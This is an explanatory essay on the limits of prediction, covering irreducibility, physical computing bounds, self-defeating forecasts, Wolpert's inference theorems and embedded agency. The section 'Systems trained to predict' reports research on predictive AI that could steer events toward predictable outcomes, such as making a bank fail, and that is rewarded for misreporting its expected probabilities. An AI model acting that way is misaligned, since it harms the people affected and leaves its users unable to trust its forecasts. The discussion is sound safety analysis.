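Discussions of irreducibility often merge Wolfram's conjecture with two theorems that concern different things.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop, with no limit on how long it runs. This question is called the halting problem. His proof constructs a program that does the opposite of whatever the supposed decider predicts. The result extends to any universal system, meaning one that can carry out any computation given the right starting state. Matthew Cook proved that the elementary automaton Rule 110 is universal, so no single method can determine, for every starting row, whether Rule 110 will ever produce a given pattern. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, reproduced Rule 110 by alternating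 three even simpler rules along the row, and more than 90% of random starting rows settled into Rule 110's behaviour on their own.

Undecidability doesn't limit predictions about a fixed number of steps. Running a million steps is enough to find out whether a pattern appears within them. A row with finitely many cells must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat, so even its long-run behaviour is decidable in principle, although a ring of 100 cells might take up to $2^{100}$ steps before repeating. The theorem also applies only to a single method that handles every case. As Tabatabaei Ghomi notes, it allows for many separate methods that each work on a broad class of cases, which is how scientists normally make predictions.

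The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, is about finite amounts of time. In its modern form, it says that for any two reasonably well-behaved functions $f$ and $g$,

$$\text{if } \frac{f(n)\log f(n)}{g(n)} \to 0, \text{ then } \mathrm{DTIME}(f) \subsetneq \mathrm{DTIME}(g).$$

Here $\mathrm{DTIME}(f)$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that a standard model of a computer can solve in at most about $f(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input. So some problems can be solved by a program in $n^3$ steps but not by any program in $n^2$. The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the same reasoning to decision-makers. According to Krumm and Müller, his result is that any general method for working out what a decision-making program will decide within a time $T$ must sometimes take longer than $T$. The theorem doesn't identify which decision-makers take this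 long to predict, so it is no evidence that a particular person, market or storm is among them.

The usual evidence that no shortcut exists for a particular system is that people have looked for one and failed. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and with three billion users there are more than $10^{2,200}$ such groups. A fast method for this problem, or for any of tens of thousands of equivalent ones, would give a fast method for all of them. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026.

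Proofs that a specific problem has no shortcut are rare, but AI systems produced two important ones in November 2026. The permanent of an $n \times n$ table of numbers is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying $n$ entries, one from each row and column. Anthropic proved that any method of computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that grows faster than any power of $n$, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The determinant, which is the same sum with the signs of some products reversed, has a fast method.

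The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, OpenAI showed in October that an exponent of 9/4 was achievable, and then proved that no method can do better. For $n = 10{,}000$, the schoolbook method takes a trillion operations, while $n^{9/4}$ is only a billion, ignoring constant factors that may be large. Matrix multiplication therefore has a substantial shortcut with a proven limit, but nobody has a comparable result for Rule 30.

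### Irreducibility and speed

If Wolfram is right that Rule 30 has no shortcut, reaching step 1,000 requires working out about a million cells. A person doing this on squared paper at one cell per second would take more than eleven days. A computer that handles a billion cells per second does the same work in a thousandth of a second, so it produces the result eleven days earlier.

Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps for a prediction, but the hardware determines how long each step takes. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than its target computes a year of the target's behaviour in 8.8 hours, even if the target is perfectly irreducible. A simulator that runs only twice as fast would still finish six months before the target does.

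Krumm and Müller describe a cook who chooses his breakfast each morning from thousands of dishes. A machine scans his apartment and his brain in the evening and simulates both overnight. If it finishes before dawn, the experimenters can tell him what he will cook before he has thought about it. Krumm and Müller argue that whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast should not matter to the question of free will. It does matter to anyone who wants to act on the prediction, because they need the result before he cooks.

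A fast simulator still needs the starting state and enough memory to hold it. If the target is chaotic, that state has to be very accurate. Parallel hardware gives only limited help. With enough processors, a machine can update a whole row of Rule 30 at once, but it has to finish each row before starting the next. A data centre with a million times as many chips of the same speed can simulate a much wider system, but it won't reach step 1,000 any sooner.

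Choosing between actions takes more computation than predicting the result of one. An agent with the thousandfold simulator needs 8.8 hours to predict the result of one plan after a year. Comparing 100 plans takes 37 days, and comparing 1,000 takes a full year. The agent could simulate the plans in parallel on more machines, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

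### Pockets of reducibility

Forecasters rarely need every detail. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, meaning aspects of its behaviour that are predictable with limited effort. He thinks science succeeds by concentrating on them.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested how common such pockets are among the 256 elementary automata. Their method, which they first described in 2004, is a form of coarse-graining:

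1. Divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells.
2. Choose a function $P$ that replaces each block with a single summary cell and discards some of the detail.
3. Look for a rule $B$ that updates the summary cells correctly without access to the discarded detail. Running the original rule $A$ for $N$ steps and then summarizing must give the same result as summarizing first and running $B$ for one step:

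$$P\big(A^N(x)\big) = B\big(P(x)\big) \quad \text{for every starting row } x.$$

The condition is strict, allowing no approximation or exceptions. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* nevertheless reports working summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. If a summary cell is black only when all three cells in its block are black, the summary follows Rule 128, under which black regions shrink from the edges until they disappear. A forecaster can therefore predict how long a large black region will last without knowing the smaller details. Rule 184 is a crude model of cars on a single-lane road, and its summary tracks traffic jams without following individual cars.

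The count of 240 includes some summaries that are nearly useless. Under Rule 110, the sequence 0 1 0 1 0 can appear only in the starting state, so a summary that records only where it occurs is blank after one step and easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that this is trivial, but it was their only example of a predictable elementary summary of an elementary rule they knew to be irreducible. They also built a more useful example by giving each cell both a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, so the system as a whole is irreducible, but anyone who cares only about the digits can predict them easily. Whether irreducibility matters to an agent depends on whether the things it cares about are predictable, as the digits are here.

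The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not simplify were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-reversed versions. They suspected that they had run out of computing power, and argued that almost every automaton becomes simpler at a large enough scale. Song and Grochow (2020) searched further in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*. Blocks of seven cells have $2^{128}$ possible black-and-white summaries, and checking a thousand per second would take about $10^{28}$ years. Their program completed the search on a laptop by abandoning each partial summary as soon as it led to a contradiction. It found 56 new simplifications, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 rules. Nobody has proved that those rules have no simplification.

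Wolfram also trained a neural network of about 800,000 parameters to find shortcuts by itself, using 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour, each 64 cells wide. It predicted the simple stretches well but got the details of the complicated ones wrong. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because the network was tiny and had to predict the continuation directly. An AI that can run the rule will get every cell right, as Wolfram acknowledges, but it has to do all the steps.

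Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out only prediction that meets the highest standards, such as perfect precision, unlimited time or a method that covers every case. No science meets those standards, but an omniscient maximizer would have to.

### Energy, matter and the fastest possible computer

Fast hardware can make up for the lack of a shortcut, so the next limit on prediction is how fast hardware can be. Physicists have derived several bounds that apply to computers of any design.

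| Limit | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer: heat released per erased bit | $k_B T \ln 2$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at 300 K |
| Bremermann: processing rate of a mass $m$ | $mc^2/h$ | $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second for 1 kg |
| Margolus–Levitin: changes of state with energy $E$ | $4E/h$ | $6.0 \times 10^{33}$ per second for 1 joule |
| Lloyd: one-kilogram computer | $4mc^2/h$ | $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second |
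| Lloyd: observable universe since the Big Bang | | $10^{120}$ operations on $10^{90}$ bits |

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum energy needed to erase information. Before the erasure, a bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case, so the number of possible states has halved and the bit's entropy has fallen by $k_B \ln 2$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, which at temperature $T$ means absorbing at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat. At room temperature, one watt is therefore enough for at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures per second. Present-day chips use many thousands of times more energy per operation than this minimum. The limit applies only to erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, without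 erasing anything along the way, though this takes more memory and more steps.

Susanne Still and colleagues connected this kind of cost to prediction in 2012. They considered a system that responds to a changing signal and so carries some information about it. Let $I_{\text{mem}}$ be the information that the system's state holds about the signal's present value, and $I_{\text{pred}}$ the information that the same state holds about the next value. The energy the system wastes is at least

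$$W_{\text{diss}} \geq k_B T\,(I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}),$$

with information in natural units, where one bit is $\ln 2$. If a sensor holds ten bits about the present temperature and only seven of them help to predict the next reading, it must waste at least three bits' worth of energy. An efficient predictor therefore keeps only the details that bear on the future, which is what a good coarse-graining does. The amounts are minute, however. A gigabyte of useless detail costs at least $2 \times 10^{-11}$ joules, far too little to constrain any present-day machine.

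Quantum mechanics limits how fast a physical system can compute. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a maximum processing rate for a given mass from Einstein's $E = mc^2$ and the quantum relation between energy and frequency. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a more exact result in 1998. A system whose average energy is $E$ above its lowest possible level needs at least a time $h/4E$, where $h$ is Planck's constant, to change into a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the first.

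In 2000, Lloyd used the Margolus–Levitin theorem to describe the "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that puts all its mass-energy into computing. It would hold about $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits and run at several hundred million degrees, which makes it impractical to build. In 2002 he applied the same reasoning to all the matter in the observable universe over its whole history. His figures are better read as estimates than as strict limits, because in 2017 Stephen Jordan described a quantum system that performs the steps of a computation faster than the theorem would suggest. This is possible because successive states need not be completely distinguishable.

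### Exhaustive search

Limits this large still matter to an agent that tries to examine every possible future. With $b$ options at each step, there are $b^d$ sequences of $d$ steps. A computer that can examine $M$ sequences can therefore look ahead

$$d = \frac{\ln M}{\ln b}$$

steps. Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Suppose, generously, that examining a line of play takes one operation.

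| Computer | Lines examined | Half-moves searched in full |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, three minutes | $4 \times 10^{10}$ | 6 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit, one second | $5 \times 10^{50}$ | 32 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit, one year | $2 \times 10^{58}$ | 37 |
| Observable universe since the Big Bang | $10^{120}$ | 77 |

A game often lasts 80 half-moves, so the entire universe could not have finished Shannon's exhaustive search of one ordinary game. Search depth grows with the logarithm of computing power, just as the prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two half-moves further in the same time. A program could save a great deal of work by never analysing the same position twice, since chess has only around $5 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions. But storing a result for each one would take far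 more than the ultimate laptop's $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits.

Trying every possible answer can take much more computation than solving the problem requires. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need $10^{62}$ centuries to find the shortest tour of 100 towns. The estimate is roughly right for a demon that checks every tour. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues used ordinary computers to find the shortest tour of 85,900 points and prove that it was the shortest. Their program ruled out enormous numbers of tours without examining each one. This worked for their map, but no known method does it quickly for every map. When finding an exact answer would take too long, an approximate one can often be found quickly. Tabatabaei Ghomi mentions an experiment in which an amoeba found reasonable solutions to a problem of this type, in a time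 that grew only in proportion to the problem's size.

The physical limits also apply to people, so they give very little indication of how far a machine could surpass them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with the resources in the first row of the table, although neither could calculate to the end of the game. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that $10^{15}$ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram is more than $10^{35}$ times higher than that.

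## Predictions that change what they predict

Better data and faster computers help a forecaster when the forecast doesn't affect what it predicts, but many forecasts do. A bank can fail because a respected analyst predicted that it would, and a traffic jam may never form because drivers heard a warning and took another road. An omniscient maximizer never faces this problem, since its predictions don't affect the events it predicts. Some forecasts cannot be right once a real forecaster announces them, however much it knows.

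### The contrarian lamp

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. The box is easy to build and completely deterministic, yet even a predictor with perfect data and unlimited computing power cannot give it a correct forecast. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

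Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce it to a short derivation. With the two possible actions written as 0 and 1, it runs as follows:

1. The predictor prints a forecast $P$, and at a later time the device takes an action $A$.
2. The forecast is correct if $P = A$.
3. The device reads the forecast and does the opposite, so $A = 1 - P$.
4. A correct forecast must therefore satisfy $P = 1 - P$. The only solution is ½, which the predictor is not allowed to print.

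More knowledge does not help the predictor. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it fails to find a correct answer. It can work out that it will print 0 and that the device will then do 1, but it cannot correctly print 1, because that would make the device do 0.

### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine could fully predict its own future. One of his arguments used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could refuse all mathematical questions and print an error message, so its response would be easy to predict.

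From 1960, Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to the brain. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of a woman's brain and deduces from it what she will decide. If she came to believe the description, her brain would change and the description would be out of date. MacKay concluded that her decision is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, and that she is free even if her brain works like a machine. Rummens and Cuypers object that he counts a prediction as true only if it would still be true after she came to believe it. By that standard, a forecast that she never sees and that turns out to be right was not true when the scientist made it.

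*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a person who can defeat a prediction without being told what it is. He wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, and he has all the information the predictor has. He repeats the predictor's calculation, sees what it implies he will do, and does something else. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help, because the information cannot yield a correct forecast.

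In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the subject can both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. They saw no reason to believe this, since the predictor has to reproduce the subject's calculations and the subject has to reproduce the predictor's. If simulating an opponent's $n$ steps takes at least $n+1$ steps, for example, each would need a bigger budget than the other for both to finish. If the predictor has the bigger budget, it finishes and predicts correctly, but if the subject does, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess.

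Lewis and Richardson accepted that for every predictor there is some possible person it cannot predict, but they denied that any one person could defeat every possible predictor. Ismael's lamp avoids their objection because it only has to read the forecast and doesn't have to calculate anything, so the predictor's speed makes no difference.

### The diagonal argument

A diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor introduced in 1891, can prove that every predictor fails somewhere. The argument uses a table with a row for each predictor and a column for each of some future yes-or-no events, filled in with the predictors' forecasts. If event 1 is arranged to be the opposite of what predictor 1 forecasts, event 2 the opposite of what predictor 2 forecasts, and so on down the diagonal, then each predictor is wrong about at least one event.

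| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 |
| Predictor 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| Predictor 3 | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| What happens | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row differs from every row above it in at least one place, however long the list is. Turing's proof about the halting problem has the same structure. The argument shows only that each predictor makes at least one mistake, and in this table each makes exactly one.

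### Wolpert's theorems

David Wolpert turned this reasoning into theorems about any physical system that predicts, observes or remembers. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts from the set $U$ of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on that set. $X(u)$ is the way the device is set up in history $u$, including the question somebody asks it, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let $\Gamma(u)$ be some fact about the history, such as the weather at noon. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?":

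$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first theorem is that every device has some $\Gamma$ that it cannot infer. To prove it, let $\Gamma$ be the device's own answer $Y$. One question is then "Will your answer be no?", and a correct reply would require $Y = -Y$, which is impossible when $Y$ is 1 or −1. The question can also be about the wider world. Suppose Laplace has to answer at eleven o'clock, and let $S$ be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if he answers yes. If the question is whether the universe will be outside $S$ at noon, either answer is wrong, because the universe will be in $S$ if he says yes and outside it if he says no.

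The second theorem is that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. Devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose two such devices, Alice and Bob, could infer each other. Bob would have a setup that guarantees $Y_B = Y_A$, a correct answer to "Is Alice answering yes?" Alice would have one that guarantees $Y_A = -Y_B$, a correct answer to "Is Bob answering no?" Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history $Y_B = Y_A = -Y_B$, which is a contradiction.

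Neither proof uses the laws of physics. Wolpert (2017) restates the results more simply in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* and points out that they hold in a finite universe without chaos and for computers more powerful than any Turing machine. They hold even if the device gives its answer after the event. Adding a second Laplacean demon to answer the questions the first can't answer doesn't help, because the two demons together count as one device, which has an unanswerable question of its own.

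The theorems rule out little beyond a device that is certain to answer every question about its own universe correctly. Wolpert shows that for any particular $\Gamma$, some possible device infers it. One device can infer another as long as the second cannot also infer the first, and among any number of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest. A machine that fails on a question about its own answer might still be excellent at forecasting storms, prices and people's decisions.

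### Why the predictor fails

Philosophers still disagree about the explanation. Rummens and Cuypers think the prediction fails because the predictor is inside the universe. An observer outside it could write down the lamp's action without affecting anything, and would always be right. But an embedded predictor's forecast is a physical event. In a deterministic universe the initial conditions fix both the forecast and the action, so nothing guarantees that they match. Whether they do depends on how the forecast affects its target. A device that does whatever is forecast makes every forecast correct. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have a negligible effect on its orbit.

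Ismael's 2019 explanation is that no predictor inside the universe can know its total state. A list of past events determines what happens next only if it is complete, and an observer cannot rule out an influence that has not yet reached her. This is true, but it applies equally to an ordinary lamp that turns on when someone flips its switch, and people predict that without difficulty. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst makes a similar objection to explanations that rely on measurement error, since an engineer could build the contrarian device so that small errors don't affect what it does.

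Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later abandoned. It relies on Humeanism, the view that laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the universe, including its future. The laws would then depend partly on what the lamp will do, so a predictor cannot be sure of them beforehand, much as nobody can be sure halfway through a new play that it is a tragedy. This may explain why a perfect predictor is impossible, but it explains less well why an imperfect predictor that knows the lamp's wiring still can't announce a correct forecast.

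Victor Gijsbers connects the paradox to Turing's results on what computers can do. The two proofs have the same form, but Wolpert's theorems also apply to devices that could solve the halting problem. The diagonal structure is therefore a more likely common cause than a limit on computation.

### Sealed forecasts

The lamp can falsify a forecast only if it receives the forecast. Aaronson (2013) points out that the paradox disappears if Alice, who is predicting Bob, seals her forecast in an envelope and opens it after the event. To prove that she has not changed the forecast, she can publish a cryptographic commitment, a scrambled version that fixes the content without revealing it. Alice could then predict Bob correctly every time with only slightly more computing power than he has. Bob could not do the same to her, which agrees with Lewis and Richardson's budgets and with Wolpert's second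 theorem.

So a machine that can compute more than a person could in principle predict someone who is determined to be unpredictable. That person's best defence is to choose at random. Scriven calculated that if a subject picks among $n$ options with a good randomizer, no predictor can have a success rate above $1/n$.

A prediction is hard to keep secret if the predictor acts on it. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The agent never states a forecast, but the driver can guess it, and may drive more carefully as a result.

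### Forecasts that are right when announced

A forecast that changes an event can still be correct if the forecaster allows for the change. Suppose a traffic service announces the probability $p$ of a jam, and drivers respond so that the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = 0.9 - 0.6p.$$

If the service announced no risk, the probability of a jam would be 0.9. If it announces 0.9, enough drivers stay away to reduce the probability to 0.36. The correct announcement is a fixed point, where the announced probability $p$ equals the resulting probability $f(p)$. Solving $p = 0.9 - 0.6p$ gives $p = 0.5625$.

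A fixed point always exists if the probability responds continuously to the forecast. Since $f(0)$ is at least 0 and $f(1)$ is at most 1, the graph of $f$ starts on or above the line where forecast and probability are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. In 1954, Herbert Simon made an argument of this kind about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separately made one about public predictions.

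The traffic service could find its fixed point by trial and error. If it starts at 0.9 and always announces the last probability it observed, its forecasts run 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.490, 0.606 and so on, and each is off by 60% as much as the one before. With a stronger response, the method can fail. If $f(p) = 1 - p$, the fixed point is 0.5, but a service that starts at 0.9 will alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied the same problem in machine learning, where a model's predictions can change the data that its developers later use to retrain it. They called this performative prediction and proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions, given some conditions on how the model's errors are measured.

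A yes-or-no forecast to the contrarian lamp has no fixed point, because a forecast of 0 leads to outcome 1 and a forecast of 1 leads to outcome 0. If the predictor may announce probabilities, and the lamp flashes red with probability $1 - p$ when told $p$, then a forecast of 0.5 is correct, though it doesn't help anyone guess the colour. Alignment theorists use the same method in reflective oracles, which are hypothetical machines that answer questions about one another and randomize when a definite answer would make itself false.

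Scriven thought a contrarian could defeat statistical forecasts as well. If he is told that he will choose from some group of options $r$% of the time, he does so $(100-r)$% of the time. This fails when $r$ is 50, because the forecast is then correct. He could make an exception and never choose from the group when told 50%, but then his response would not be continuous in $r$.

### Systems trained to predict

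Some events have more than one fixed point. For example, a bank might have a 10% chance of failing if the announced probability of failure is below 40%, but a 99% chance if it is above 60%, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money. Between 40% and 60%, the chance rises in a straight line. Forecasts of 10%, about 49% and 99% would all be correct once announced. Forecasters are often scored by squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). At a fixed point with forecast probability $p$, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% one. A system that chose the forecast with the lowest expected error would announce 99%, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

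Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, raise this concern about using language models as predictors. In their example, a model forecasts that the stock market will fall, its users sell, and their selling makes it fall. A system that selects forecasts for accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, which could be dangerous because, as they note, living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

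The highest-scoring forecast need not even be a fixed point. In the traffic example, the expected squared error is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1 - f(p))\,p^2 = 0.9 - 2.4p + 2.2p^2.$$

This is smallest at $p \approx 0.545$, where the true probability of a jam is 0.573. The system makes a jam a little more likely by announcing a slightly low number, which moves the odds further from even and makes the outcome easier to forecast. The gain is tiny here, but it rewards the system for misreporting what it expects.

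Whether training produces such behaviour is uncertain. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a model trained on historical records does no better in training by considering the effects of its forecasts, because those forecasts never influenced the records. For the same reason, training doesn't penalize it for considering them. How it behaves once people act on its forecasts depends on how it generalizes. If developers instead rewarded a model for the accuracy of forecasts that people had already acted on, training would create a direct incentive for such behaviour.

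One proposed remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The users commit to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain result, and ask the model to predict what would happen given that result. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this because other AI systems might work out the forecast and respond to it anyway. They are more hopeful about asking the model about a world without powerful AI, or about the past, which a forecast cannot affect.

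In an experiment published in 2026 that demonstrated a related effect, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. The self-fulfilling forecasts were other people's descriptions of AI, so the result is not evidence that models choose their own forecasts based on the effects those forecasts will have.

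### Predicting one's own choice

An agent that tries to predict its own decision by simulating itself completely, step by step, can't in general finish before it decides. Suppose it takes $T$ steps to decide, including the steps spent on the simulation. The simulation takes at least $T$ steps, and the agent needs at least one more to use the result, so $T$ would have to be at least $T + 1$, which is impossible.

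Takács (2024), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, goes further and holds that even a fully deterministic agent cannot predict its own future states. This is too strong if it is meant to cover every prediction. Someone who has ordered the same coffee every morning for years can predict tomorrow's order without simulating anything. Learning of a prediction also doesn't have to make it false. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a man who hears that he will help his neighbour repair a shed tomorrow, sees no good reason not to, and does it. But no agent can have a method that predicts all of its own choices, including those where it would act against the prediction. Reasoning about one's own choice can also lead to bad decisions, as in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent takes five dollars instead of ten because of what it has proved about itself.

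Language models have some ability to predict their own behaviour. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained several models to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own responses better than a different model trained on the same records of its behaviour, which suggests that it was using information about itself that the records did not contain. The advantage held only on simple tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices that were never described as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking.

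Other results from 2025 are less favourable. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models to judge sentences and compared the judgments with the probabilities the models assigned. They found no sign that a model's judgments predicted its own probabilities better than a similar model's judgments did. Casey Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance, and several grew more overconfident as they worked through a long task. These are ordinary mistakes that better training could reduce. The diagonal argument does not explain them, because none of the models was acting to contradict its own forecast.

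## Agents that are part of the world they model

A real agent has to predict a world that includes itself and, often, other agents trying to predict it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational learner, leaves this out. Since about 2015, theorists have looked for versions of AIXI that are part of the world they predict.

### AIXI

AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. In each cycle it takes an action $a$, then receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. Its goal is the largest total reward up to some final cycle $m$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice in cycle $k$ as

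$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $U$. It takes actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so it is one hypothesis about the environment. The last sum includes only the programs that print exactly the sequence in question, so any program that contradicts AIXI's experience drops out.
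- The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ depends on the program's length $\ell(q)$ in bits. Every extra bit halves it, so a 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one.
- The bracket is the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima work like Shannon's exhaustive chess search. AIXI averages over what the environment might do and picks the best action whenever it is its own turn.

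*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper in which Hutter introduced AIXI, derives the weights from a thought experiment in which a universal machine runs a sequence of coin flips as its program. The probability of flipping a particular 20-bit program is $2^{-20}$.

This way of weighting hypotheses makes AIXI a very good predictor. A forecaster loses one bit to a rival when it gives a 50% probability to an outcome that the rival correctly predicted with certainty. If some 1,000-bit program predicts the environment well, AIXI's predictions will lose at most about 1,000 bits to it over all time. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) even describes AIXI as the first complete theory of AI, one that leaves only "pure computational questions".

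### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant think AIXI leaves out much more than limits on computation. They compare it to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her decisions are part of it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

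AIXI is dualistic because nothing in its environment can alter how it chooses. It could learn that low rewards follow a fire in the server room, but its formula still assumes it will pick the best action in every later cycle.

An embedded agent is also too small to store a full description of even one possible world. A machine with a terabyte of memory would in general need the whole terabyte just to record what that memory contains, which leaves no room for the rest of the world. Standard Bayesian learning requires even more memory, since the learner starts with a full description of every possible world and rules out those that conflict with the evidence.

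An agent might know the laws of its world and its starting state, which can be short, without being able to work out what follows from them. For example, a person can know the rule for the cellular automaton Rule 30 without knowing what its millionth row looks like. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for such ignorance, because it gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what an agent believes. This assumption is called logical omniscience, and logical induction is one attempt to relax it.

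Demski and Garrabrant, like Soares, accept that a model can be useful even if nobody could run it. They object that AIXI succeeds by updating its beliefs over a list of complete hypotheses that includes the truth, and that an embedded agent also faces problems of a different kind. People evidently cope with these problems, using rough models of tables and chairs instead of atoms, so an embedded agent can reason well. But theorists have no account of how it does so that is as exact as their account of AIXI.

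### The grain of truth

A learner has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment some positive probability at the start. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such a learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. This holds even if the environment changes over time or contains other agents that are learning.

A learner without a grain of truth can go badly wrong. Suppose someone is tossing a fair coin, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 75% of the time or 25% of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, a difference of ten between heads and tails is typical, and it gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for one false hypothesis over the other. Later the balance of heads and tails will reverse and the learner will become just as sure of the other hypothesis,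 and it will keep switching between the two forever.

AIXI has a grain of truth in any computable environment, but not in a world that contains another AIXI. Its list covers environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. To choose between two actions, AIXI has to compare two such numbers, and no finite amount of computation is sure to settle which is larger, because either estimate might still rise. AIXI's choices are therefore harder to compute than any environment on its list, and so is a world that depends on those choices. AIXI might still do well in such a world, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

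*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing hypothesis to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each keep a list of strategies that the other might use, and Alice's best strategy is missing from Bob's list. When Bob adds it, he expects something different from Alice, so his own best strategy may change to one that is missing from her list. When she adds that strategy, her best strategy may change in turn. To end this process, theorists need a list that already contains the best strategies of the agents who use it.

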